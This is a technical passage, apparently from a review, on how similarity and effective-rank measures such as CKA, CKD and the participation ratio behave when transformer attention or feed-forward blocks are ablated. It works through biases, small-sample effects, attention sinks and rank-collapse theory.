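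The threshold is stricter than an ablation study needs. Running the same network twice on the same text gives the same states, apart from rounding, so any drop in CKA below 1 after an ablation is real. A very small drop can still accompany a large loss of decodable information. Deleting components from the smallest upwards is also the hardest case for CKA. Ablating a block usually changes large components too, and CKA responds to those changes much sooner.

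### How one token can decide the score

CKA can also fail in the opposite direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single state far enough away brings CKA close to zero, even if all the other states stay exactly where they were. Their result uses the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. It roughly counts the directions that carry most of the variance: it is 100 for a hundred equal variances and 3.9 for the uneven hundred in the example above. If the state x moves infinitely far, CKA tends to

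√(participation ratio) / (n − 1) × ‖x‖² / (average squared length)

where x and the average refer to the original centred states. For 1,000 tokens with the uneven variances and a state of typical length, this limit is 0.002.

With the same 1,000 tokens, moving one state by 100 times the typical length, in a direction that no other state uses, already lowers CKA to about 0.05. Shifts of this size are realistic because the first token's state can be very large. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues measured it at up to about 310 times the size of the other tokens' states. If the first token is one of the rows, and an ablation removes the feed-forward block that makes its state so large, CKA will be close to zero even if no other token has changed.

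If the ablation leaves the large state in place, CKA instead overstates the similarity. Both tables of inner products then contain the same enormous entry, which outweighs all the others. In the example with 1,000 tokens, CKA would be 0.997 even if the other 999 ablated states were unrelated to the intact ones.

Averaging over tokens does not solve this, because every average then includes the first token. In Gahtan and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 12B was the only one of the 16 models whose layers appeared less alike than uncorrelated updates would make them. The anomaly disappeared when they scaled every token's state to the same length before averaging. This scaling is therefore a useful alternative to leaving out the first token.

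Davari and colleagues derive a related result for groups of states. Suppose a straight boundary separates the states of singular nouns from those of plural nouns, and an ablation pushes all the plural ones further from the boundary. The same linear classifier still labels every noun correctly, but CKA falls. If the two groups are equal in size, then as the push grows, CKA approaches the share of the variance between the groups multiplied by the square root of the participation ratio. For example, if that share is 10% and the participation ratio is 4, CKA approaches 0.2.

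Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation method that raises or lowers CKA with almost no change in the network's behaviour. A low score therefore shows that the arrangement of the states has changed, but not that the change is harmful.

### Bias from small samples

CKA also tends to be too high when there are few tokens and many coordinates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two completely unrelated sets of random states. If both have d coordinates, the expected score is about

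d / (n + d)

Under the approximation, unrelated states would score 0.98 with 20 tokens and 1,000 coordinates. Gahtan and colleagues simulated unrelated Gaussian states with 10,000 rows and 1,024 coordinates and got 0.093, which matches the approximation.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold the inner product of each token's state with itself. This product is always positive, and when the states have many coordinates, it is much larger than the state's inner product with any other state. Both tables therefore have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them look alike whatever the states contain.

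The approximation assumes that the states vary equally in all directions, which hidden states don't. A similar calculation with uneven variances replaces d with roughly the participation ratio. For the hundred components with a participation ratio of 3.9, 20 unrelated tokens would score about 0.16 instead of the 0.83 that d = 100 implies. The bias therefore depends on the model and the layer, and can't be calculated from the number of coordinates alone.

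To estimate directly how high CKA is when tokens are mismatched, one can shuffle the rows of Y, pairing each intact state with the ablated state of some other token, and compute CKA again. Murphy and colleagues did this when comparing image networks with recordings of human brain activity. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was as high after shuffling as before, so it gave no evidence that the networks and brains responded alike to particular images. For brain scans, the score was only slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one.

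A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal entries and adjusts the centring accordingly. It ranges from −1 to 1, and was about zero for shuffled and random data in Murphy and colleagues' tests. The correction matters most for small samples. Gahtan and colleagues, who used 10,000 passages per model, found that it made almost no difference to their results.

Even the debiased version is not free of bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a sample without some bias, and that the same holds for the squared Procrustes distance. They therefore studied the distance between the two tables instead of the angle. Let K and H be the centred tables for the two sets of states, each divided by the number of coordinates. The squared centered kernel distance (CKD) is

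CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨H, H⟩ − 2⟨K, H⟩

where ⟨K, H⟩ is the average product of matching entries. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator, which skips every term in which an input or a neuron meets itself. Xiong and colleagues also derived a limit on the estimator's error. For M inputs and samples of N₁ and N₂ neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. The variance of the estimate is then at most a constant times

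CKD² · ε + ε²

The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, so natural text or images do not require exponentially more samples. The limit also becomes tighter as the two sets of states become more alike, which helps when comparing a model with a mildly ablated copy. The terms for neurons matter for brain recordings, which capture only a small part of a brain region. An ablation study can record every coordinate, so its only sampling error comes from the choice of inputs.

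CKD also has weaknesses. It depends on scale, so halving every state produces a distance equal to three quarters of the size of the intact table. It also keeps CKA's weighting by squared variance, so deleting the ninety-nine small components gives a distance of only a tenth of that size. Xiong and colleagues present it as a measure whose errors they can calculate, not as a better measure in general. They also warn that bootstrapping, the usual way to get error bars by resampling the data, is unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. This mainly affects very mild ablations.

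### The choice of inputs

A larger sample makes the score more precise, but only for the kind of input it contains. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) drew 500 random subsets of 10,000 images and found that linear CKA was stable for every pair of models. Scores from a narrow radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives weight only to pairs of images with nearby states, varied slightly more even with 30,000 images, because fine local structure depends more on which images are in the sample.

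The choice of images can change the conclusion drawn from CKA. *Dogs aren’t Cars* (2026) reports that differences between categories dominate CKA when the images cover many categories. Two networks that both tell dogs from cars will then score high, even if they represent the relationships among individual dogs differently. On such a mixed set, the lowest-capacity models resembled each other most. Restricting the images to dog breeds removed the broad categories and revealed that networks with different designs represented the images differently.

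Text has similar broad categories. If the inputs mix program code, French and English news, a few large components will probably separate these groups. An ablation could then destroy most of the distinctions within each group and still leave CKA near 1, as in the example with one large component and ninety-nine small ones. Computing CKA separately for each group would show that loss. One can also remove the largest one or three components from both sets before computing the score, as Gahtan and colleagues did to check their results.

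Linear CKA can also miss structure other than overall direction. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) tested CKA on 500 points lying on five concentric rings that merged step by step into a single ring. The test used an RBF kernel with a wide bandwidth, which makes CKA behave almost like linear CKA. CKA failed to track the merging, but a version that used only near neighbours ranked the steps well.

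### Results on benchmarks

Despite these problems, linear CKA ranked first for language models when *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests. Some tests check whether a measure gives lower similarity scores to pairs of models whose predictions differ more. Others check whether it can separate groups of models with different training, such as those trained on correct labels and those trained on random ones. Over all tests, linear CKA ranked eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The language models were BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B.

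CKA ranked first but did not do well on every test. For BERT models that classified film reviews, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the distance between layers, 0.48 with differences in the models' predictions, and −0.06 with differences in accuracy. Islam and colleagues reran the six tests on BERT and ALBERT, using their wide RBF kernel instead of the linear one, and CKA again ranked clearly first for language. Because they used the same tests and two of the same models, this mainly shows that the result is reproducible.

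CKA did better in Ding and colleagues' wider benchmark than in their deletion test alone. They computed rank correlations between each measure's dissimilarity scores and differences in accuracy between models or layers. CKA had the highest correlations, 0.88 and 0.91 on two probing tasks, when the states came from different layers of BERT models with different starting weights. It had the lowest in the deletion test, 0.75 against 0.86 for the Procrustes distance and 0.87 for PWCCA. The averages over all their language tests were close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

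These benchmarks give only indirect evidence about ablations. ReSi compares separately trained models, mostly at their last hidden layer. Such models do not share coordinates, so ignoring rotations is an advantage. An ablated model shares its coordinates with the intact one, so ignoring rotations discards usable information. A test by Hayne and colleagues is closer because it used ablations, though in image networks. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, CKA did worst relative to the other two measures on the deletion test, which is the part that most resembles removing something from a single model.

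## What does a fall in effective rank mean?

Effective rank counts the directions that a set of states occupies, and the rank loss is the difference between the counts for the intact and ablated models. Unlike hidden-state divergence and linear CKA, this doesn't require matching each ablated state with its intact version. There are several ways to count directions, and on the same states one method can give 88 and another 4.

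### Why exact rank doesn't help

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so a direction in which the hidden states barely differ counts as much as one in which they differ a lot. Hidden states almost always vary at least slightly in as many directions as the sample size allows. The centred hidden states of 20 prompts will therefore usually have a rank of 19 both before and after an ablation, even if nearly all the variation afterwards lies along a single line.

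*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), a study of image networks trained without labels, points out that rounding errors alone can change the exact rank dramatically. A common remedy is to count only the singular values above a threshold, such as 10⁻⁷ × the longer side of the matrix × the largest singular value. With 10,000 tokens, that threshold is a thousandth of the largest singular value. The threshold falls whenever the largest singular value does, so an ablation that shrinks only that value can raise the count.

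### Three continuous counts

Continuous measures of effective rank give less weight to directions with less variance. Del Giudice (2020) describes the resulting value as the equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. A hundred directions with unequal variance therefore count as fewer than 100.

The usual definition comes from *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007). It divides each singular value σᵢ by the sum of them all, which gives a set of shares pᵢ, and then takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

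pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is log k and the effective rank is k. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and scaling or rotating the whole set of states does not change it. RankMe applies the same formula to a network's output vectors, with a tiny constant added to each share.

Another version replaces the singular values with the variances λᵢ, which are proportional to their squares. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses this version and also calls it RankMe. The two versions are easy to confuse because Roy and Vetterli's formula works for any matrix. It uses singular values when applied to the matrix of hidden states, and variances when applied to their covariance matrix. One of Roy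 and Vetterli's examples is the covariance matrix of two strongly correlated variables, which has an exact rank of 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1.

The participation ratio, which appeared earlier in the limits on CKA, also starts from the variances but uses no entropy:

participation ratio = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

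The three measures can differ widely. In the earlier example, one component has a variance of 100 and ninety-nine have a variance of 1. The singular values are proportional to 10 for the large component and 1 for each of the others, so the large component's share is 10/109, or 9%. The entropy is 4.48 and the effective rank is 88. With variances, the large component's share is 100/199, or 50%, the entropy is 2.98 and the effective rank is 20. The participation ratio is 3.9, as before. The three measures always come in this order, from largest to smallest, unless all the non-zero variances are equal, in which case the measures are equal too.

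The table shows how they respond when an ablation changes this set of states.

| Change to the centred states | Exact rank | Effective rank (singular values) | Effective rank (variances) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Halve every state | 100 | 88 | 20 | 3.9 |
| Delete 50 small components | 50 | 40 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Delete the large component | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
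| Delete the large component and 50 small ones | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Deleting the large component removes half the total variance but raises all three continuous measures, because the remaining variance is spread evenly. In the last row, more than half the directions are gone, but the only continuous measure that falls is the version based on singular values, and the participation ratio rises more than twelvefold.

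All three measures are also sensitive to the loss of small components, which barely changes linear CKA. When an ablation deletes 50 small components, the effective rank based on singular values falls by 55%, the one based on variances by 66% and the participation ratio by 44%, while linear CKA between the intact and ablated states is still 0.998.

### Counts, shares and entropies

A rank loss also needs a unit. If effective rank falls from 20 to 15 in a model with 1,000 coordinates, the loss is 5 directions, 0.25 of the intact rank, or 0.005 of the available coordinates. Some studies report the entropy without taking its exponential, which makes the same loss 0.29 with natural logarithms or 0.42 in bits. A drop given only as 0.40 would be negligible as a number of directions but substantial as a share of the intact rank.

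Dividing the effective rank by the number of coordinates makes sense when models differ in width. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) calls the result the proportional effective rank and uses it to compare weight matrices and gradients, rather than hidden states, across Pythia models of different sizes. An ablated model has the same width as the intact one, so dividing its effective rank by that of the intact model gives a ratio that is easier to interpret.

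### Shared vectors and very large states

The formulas do not specify whether to centre the states first. Suppose the states have a hundred components, each with variance 1, and every state also contains the same vector of length 30, pointing along one of the components. With centring, all three measures give 100. Without it, they give 58, 2.2 and 1.2, because the shared vector makes one direction much larger than the rest. An ablation that removed only this vector would raise all three uncentred values to 100 without changing the differences between tokens.

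RankMe's formula does not centre the states, but Li et al. and Chun et al. do, so removing a vector shared by all the states would not change the counts in those two papers.

Centring does not solve the problem of a single very large state. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove how strongly such a state dominates the uncentred count. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value then satisfies

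σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, is higher the more closely the other states line up with the first token's. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first state is 300 times as long as each of the others, the largest direction has at least 98.9% of the total squared length. The effective rank based on squared singular values can then be at most 1.15, however the other 999 states are arranged. The version based on unsquared singular values could still reach about 350.

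Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the effect by removing the first feed-forward block's output in Llama 3 8B, for the first token only. That token's state no longer became very large, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 in layers where it normally drops to 0.02. This partial ablation therefore raised the effective rank. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the large values develop in several stages, so removing a single stage had only part of this effect.

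These entropies are hard to convert into a number of directions because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe such values both as bits and as normalised entropy. A value of 0.45 means an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, but about 11 for a 200-token text if it is a share of the maximum possible entropy.

If the rows include the first token, an ablation that covers this early feed-forward block may thus raise the rank even while it destroys other directions. Leaving out the first token or rescaling the states helps, as it does for CKA.

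### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the token states of each text into one row can also change the rank. Suppose the states have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions. One direction reflects the topic and is constant within a text, while the other 99 vary independently from token to token. With one row per token, every measure gives 100. Averaging 100 tokens per text leaves the variance of the topic direction at 1 but reduces the others to 0.01. These variances have the same proportions as those in the example above, so the three measures give 88, 20 and 3.9, although nothing in the model has changed.

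Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, found a large effect of this kind in small networks with six feed-forward blocks and no attention. They trained the networks on artificial sequences of 16 symbols, in which each symbol was drawn at random with probabilities that depended on the one before. The influence of earlier symbols faded within about five steps in some sequences and took about 31 in others. For the slower sequences, the effective rank of the averaged states fell 6.5-fold from the first layer to the last, but the effective rank computed with one row per token did not fall.

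They attribute the whole fall to averaging, because slow sequences stay among a few symbols for a long time and so their averages form a few clusters. This can't be the full explanation, because the same clustered sequences also supplied the averages at the first layer, where the rank was 6.5 times higher. The network must have changed how the token states average out. They are still right that a fall in the rank of averaged states does not show that the token states occupy fewer directions.

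In a follow-up, *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained matching networks with attention. On the slow sequences, attention pushed the effective rank in the first layer above 16, the number of input dimensions, but on the fast sequences, the networks with and without attention had much the same geometry. How much a component contributes to rank can therefore also depend on the text researchers choose.

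### Small samples and noise

With n centred rows, no measure can exceed n − 1, and estimates fall short well before they reach this ceiling. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio, which holds best when the states have similar lengths and the numbers involved are large. For n inputs and q recorded neurons,

1 / measured ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/true

The middle term matters only when some neurons are not recorded, so an ablation study can drop it. With 20 prompts, a true participation ratio of 50 would be estimated at about 14, and one of 25 at about 11, so an ablation that halved the true value would appear to lower it by only 22%. With 1,000 independent inputs, the estimates would be about 48 and 24, and the halving would be clear. A thousand tokens from a few texts would give less accurate estimates, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

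As in CKA, the bias comes from terms that pair an input with itself. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over distinct inputs. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token of each sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, although it still roughly followed the rise and fall of rank across the layers. The corrected estimate barely depended on the number of sentences.

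Noise usually raises the estimate. Oskin measured the participation ratio of token states averaged over a limited number of contexts, which left some noise spread about evenly over all coordinates. If the true states have a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, and noise adds a variance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 coordinates, the participation ratio rises from 10 to 39. In Oskin's models, the variance that produced this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, enough to create false differences in rank. To avoid this, he split the contexts into two halves and used only the variation that the halves shared.

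Partial ablations may cause a similar rise in effective rank. Zeroing a random selection of a matrix's weights changes its output in many directions, which can offset the loss of directions the intact block supplied.

### Which directions were lost

A reliable fall in effective rank shows that fewer directions now account for most of the variation, but not which directions were lost. The four nouns in the earlier example varied along two coordinates, one for grammatical role and one for number. Their effective rank, computed from singular values, is 1.9, and it falls to 1 whether the grammatical role or the number coordinate is deleted.

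Effective rank can also stay the same when each token's hidden state changes. If an ablation shuffled the hidden states among the tokens, the effective rank would not change, because the set of states would be the same. Hidden-state divergence would detect the change.

A linear probe can still succeed when the rank is low, because separating two classes takes only one direction. Garrido and colleagues show that the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach on its training data rises with rank, but levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes. In their experiments with image networks, a high rank was necessary for good results but did not guarantee them. They advise comparing ranks only between versions of the same method.

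### Falling rank in models that are improving

Effective rank can fall while a model gets better, so a lower rank does not always mean damage. Li and colleagues tracked the variance-based effective rank through the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. They ran 15,000 web texts through saved checkpoints of each model and computed the rank from the last token's state at the last layer. The training loss fell almost steadily, while the rank collapsed during the first steps, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. In the OLMo 2 7B model, further rises and falls followed.

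While the rank was growing, Pythia models increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in their training data. This match levelled off or weakened slightly when the rank began to fall. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mostly during the fall, while accuracy on science questions from SciQ improved in both periods. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts during the fall. However, the timing alone does not show that the lower rank caused the improvement.

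Later stages of training can also raise or lower the rank. Fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences raised it, and performance improved on data like the training data but got worse on other data. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards lowered the rank, and the models earned more reward but gave less varied answers.

Haggi-Mani and Rish's small networks are a more extreme case. On the fast sequences, the effective rank after training fell from 14.4 in the first layer to 1.7 in the last, while the loss came within 0.001 of the best possible value for a network without access to context. They interpret the collapse as the network discarding irrelevant information, but the rank could have taken any value without affecting the loss. They measured it on the states of visible symbols, while training scored only the predictions for hidden symbols. Without attention,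 the visible symbols' states could not influence those predictions.

As effective rank falls during training, the later layers adapt to the new arrangement of the hidden states, but after an ablation they keep the weights that suited the old one. The same fall could therefore be harmless in training and damaging after an ablation.

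## Should removing feed-forward blocks lower the rank more than removing attention?

For ordinary transformers, the expected result depends on which rank one measures and how one disables attention. Attention adds a weighted average of the visible tokens' content to each token, and averaging makes tokens more alike. Feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to each token separately. This suggests that attention lowers the rank of the hidden states and feed-forward blocks restore it, so removing the feed-forward blocks should lower the rank more. However, the 2021 theorem usually cited to support this idea concerns networks without a residual stream.

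### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a stack of attention blocks with no feed-forward blocks and no skip connections, the vectors of all tokens in a text can converge very quickly to a single vector. The skip connection is the "h +" in h′ = h + Attn(LN(h)). Without it, each block's output replaces the running vector instead of adding to it.

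Write token i's vector as m + rᵢ, where m is the same for all tokens and rᵢ is the token's own deviation. Let r be the overall size of the deviations. The argument has four steps:

1. The attention score between tokens i and j multiplies m + rᵢ by m + rⱼ, with the query and key matrices in between. This gives four terms, which pair m with m, rᵢ with m, m with rⱼ, and rᵢ with rⱼ.
2. The softmax ignores anything that is the same for every j, so the first two terms drop out. The third is the same for every i. Only the last term can make two tokens attend differently, and its size is proportional to r².
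3. If r is small, all tokens therefore have nearly the same attention weights, with differences of about r².
4. Each token's output is a weighted average of the vectors m + rⱼ, multiplied by fixed matrices. The weights sum to one, so m contributes equally to every token. Two outputs differ only through the differences in weights (about r²) multiplied by the deviations (about r), which gives r³.

The result is a bound on the deviations after one block, r(next) ≤ c·r³, where c depends on the size of the weights. After L blocks it becomes

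r(L) ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L)

The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one block, about 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three. With r = 2, the bound grows with depth, so it doesn't guarantee convergence. In experiments, however, they saw convergence well outside the range that the bound covers.

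Some details of real models weaken the effect. According to the later theory summarised in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), convergence is slower when each token can attend to only a few others, and attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum.

### Rank within a text and rank across texts

The theorem is about the tokens of one text, but many studies take one state per text, as Li and colleagues did when they followed the last token's state through training. The rank within a text and the rank across texts can be very different. If every token in a text had the same vector, but each of 1,000 texts had a different one, the uncentred rank within each text would be 1, while the rank across texts could be in the hundreds. If all the texts instead ended in the same state, the last tokens would not vary at all, however much the tokens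 within each text did.

Centring can also hide collapse, because effective rank ignores overall scale. Shrinking all the deviations in a text a millionfold leaves the effective rank of the centred states unchanged, so a text could be almost completely collapsed in Dong and colleagues' sense and still have a high centred rank. Detecting the collapse requires the uncentred rank or, as in their experiments, the size of the deviations relative to the size of the states.

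### What prevents collapse in ordinary transformers

In ordinary transformers, skip connections carry part of the input through every layer unchanged, so the differences between tokens can survive at any depth. Dong and colleagues considered this the main protection against collapse, and they did not claim that ordinary transformers collapse. A feed-forward block that stretches differences between its inputs can slow the convergence, but this effect appears in their bound only as a larger constant c.

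Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran the models on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens' hidden states converged rapidly in all three, and keeping the feed-forward blocks did not seem to help. They suggest that this result understates what the feed-forward blocks can do, because removing the skip connections gave those blocks inputs unlike any from training.

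Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, goes further, arguing that the feed-forward block is not needed to prevent collapse. The central theorem is that for almost every input below the maximum rank, adding the attention output to the residual stream raises the rank. The exceptions are special cases, such as an output that exactly cancels the stream. As stated, the theorem is weaker than it seems, because inputs below the maximum rank are already a negligible share of all possible inputs. Considering only inputs of the same rank would probably repair the argument. The theorem also concerns exact rank, so it doesn't show that the effective rank stays high.

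Attention blocks can create directions outside the span of the original token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), because their value and output matrices can send a vector in a new direction. Cirrincione describes creating such directions as the real function of the feed-forward block and claims that no stack of attention blocks can do it. This is too strong, and Cirrincione's own proof uses an example in which the value and output matrices do so.

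Suppose three tokens lie at 1, −1 and 0 along one direction. An attention block with equal weights could write their running averages, 1, 0 and 0, into a second direction, which would raise the rank from 1 to 2. A feed-forward block could also raise it to 2 by writing their absolute values, 1, 1 and 0. The attention block does this by averaging across tokens, while the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. The limit on attention, as Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) state in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, is that the block's output is a linear function of its normalised inputs as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

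The two accounts differ less than Cirrincione suggests. In both, attention without skip connections can collapse, skip connections are enough to prevent collapse, and feed-forward blocks add a kind of non-linearity that attention lacks. Neither predicts how much effective rank a trained model loses when one of its blocks is removed.

Ndubuaku and colleagues' experiments support the shared part. They trained language models that had attention and skip connections but no feed-forward blocks. In a 20-layer model with 512 coordinates, the effective rank was at least 173 at every layer. Training without skip connections raised the loss by 0.75 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by more than half.

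### Rank changes in intact models

Several studies have measured how each block changes the hidden states of an intact model. They mostly agree that feed-forward blocks change the geometry more than attention blocks do, but disagree on whether feed-forward blocks raise the rank.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, ran web text through six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They scaled every state to length 1 and computed a diversity score, which is 1 minus the squared length of the average state. The score is 0 if all the states point the same way. Attention often lowered the score and the feed-forward block often raised it again, as the simple picture predicts. But the score does not measure rank. If half the states pointed one way and half the opposite way, the score would be at its maximum of 1, although the states would lie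 on a single line.

They also split each feed-forward output into a part along the current state, which only changes the state's length, and a part perpendicular to it, which turns the state. Keeping only the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model, while keeping only the part along the state raised it by 7.19 to 12.96. The useful part of the output therefore turns the state. This is partly expected, since the perpendicular part covers all but one of the hundreds or thousands of available directions.

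*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for effective rank. It compares the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward block in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at what it calls the bottleneck layer. On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% and the feed-forward block lowered it by 6.6%, and the directions were the same for both models on all three question sets. Very large states, which some feed-forward blocks create, could produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the feed-forward block doesn't always raise the rank.

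*Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 vision-language models using a score that combines two measures. One is the absolute change in effective rank, as a share of the maximum rank. The other is the share of the new states that lies outside the directions the old states occupied. The average score was 0.06 for attention blocks and 0.21 for feed-forward blocks. Feed-forward blocks therefore changed the states' geometry more, but the score doesn't show whether they raised the rank because it ignores the sign of the rank change.

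When Xi and colleagues replaced the learned query, key and value weights with random ones, the score for attention rose to 0.44. If averaging alone kept attention within the existing directions, it should have done so with random weights too. These models seem to have learned the behaviour, though part of the difference could come from random weights producing larger outputs.

The outputs of the two blocks also differ in rank. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), keeping 39.1% of the dimensions of an attention output recovered over 99% of the performance lost by zeroing it. Feed-forward outputs needed 95.3%. Zeroing an attention output should therefore remove fewer directions, but this doesn't determine how far the rank of the residual stream falls, because other blocks may write to the same directions.

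### Inside the feed-forward block

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, looked inside the feed-forward block for the source of the extra directions. They trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured the block's hidden layer before and after the activation function. They pooled all tokens, centred the values and computed the participation ratio and the entropy of the variances. A few directions held most of the variance before the activation. Both measures were higher afterwards, so the variance had spread over more directions.

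The size of the effect depended on the model's design and training. In GPT-2-style models without layer normalisation, the activation function GELU barely changed the distribution of variance in the early layers, while ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, raised the participation ratio in the first two layers roughly 20- to 300-fold. The effect also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. With the common optimiser AdamW, the early layers had very few effective directions before the activation, and the activation greatly increased the number. With the newer Muon, the early layers had more effective directions before the activation, and the increase was small. A large increase can therefore mean that the block is compensating for an unusually low rank at its input.

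These numbers describe the block's hidden layer, which in GPT-2 is four times as wide as the residual stream, not the stream itself. The down matrix compresses the hidden layer's values into the stream, where they are added to the output of every earlier block. The participation ratio could therefore double in the hidden layer but hardly change in the stream.

Kang's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, tracked effective rank in toy transformers and found that the roles of attention and feed-forward blocks depended on the task. Looking up stored pairs relied mainly on attention, while modular addition needed both. Freezing the first layer's weights during training, so that it could not learn to compress the residual stream, moved the compression to later layers. If the same holds for language models, a block's effect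 on rank depends on more than whether it is attention or feed-forward.

### Training without the block

Training a model without a block lets the other weights compensate for its absence. Ablating the block after training does not, so the two experiments can give very different results.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, trained small image models without feed-forward blocks. They compared these with otherwise identical models that applied a GELU to the value vectors inside the attention block. For each image, they took the state of the token that the classifier uses. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the summed squares of these states, then divided by the number of coordinates. This measures rank across a dataset rather than across the tokens of one image.

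Across four datasets and three model sizes, the GELU raised the rank in ten of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in two. The largest increase was from 0.406 to 0.508, on the CIFAR-100 image set. In a deeper model on the same data, the rank was 0.586 with or without the GELU, although accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with it. On all four datasets, attention-only models with 12 layers had a higher rank than those with 6 layers and the same width, so the results show no sign of a collapse that worsens with depth. Kim and colleagues give no ranks for standard models with feed-forward blocks, so their results show the effect of a non-linearity rather than the effect of the whole block.

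Ndubuaku and colleagues provide a more complete comparison with their language models. Removing a model's feed-forward blocks also removes most of its parameters and much of its computation, so they compared their 20-layer attention-only model, with 24 million parameters, to three standard transformers.

| Standard transformer | Parameters | Advantage in loss over the attention-only model |
|---|---|---|
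| Same depth (20 layers) | 87 million | 0.470 nats |
| Same training computation (9 layers) | 43 million | 0.263 nats |
| Same number of parameters (4 layers) | 24 million | 0.0055 nats |

The attention-only model gave the correct next token about 37% less probability (geometric mean) than the standard model at equal depth, but only about 0.5% less at an equal number of parameters. A second pair of runs gave almost the same difference as the latter, 0.0054 nats, while in a third pair the standard model became unstable late in training and finished behind. The main training text was synthetic and rich in reasoning. On educational web text, which requires more factual knowledge, the gap at equal size was 0.040 nats, or about 4%. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks matter mostly for their parameters rather than their particular form. All their models had at most 87 million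 parameters, so this may not hold for large ones.

Even the figure of 0.470 nats does not measure the effect of an ablation, because the attention-only model had learned to work without feed-forward blocks. In Mudarisov and colleagues' trained models, keeping only the part of the feed-forward output along the current state raised the loss by at least 7.19 and was about as harmful as removing the whole output. The models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the damage from an ablation comes from the other weights' dependence on the missing blocks. Most of the loss of rank could come from this dependence too.

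### Predictions for zeroed keys, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs

The following predictions are inferences from the theory and results above, not measurements. They assume that the ablation covers every layer, that the model has no biases, and that it encodes position only by rotating queries and keys.

Zeroing the attention output in every layer stops tokens from exchanging information, so each token's final state depends only on which token it is. Within one text, the rank should not collapse, because different tokens still have different states. But repeated tokens have identical states, so a text with 60 different tokens can have a rank of at most 60. Across texts, if every prompt ends with the same question mark, all the last-token states will be identical and have no variance. Removing attention would then lower the rank across texts far more than removing the feed-forward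 blocks.

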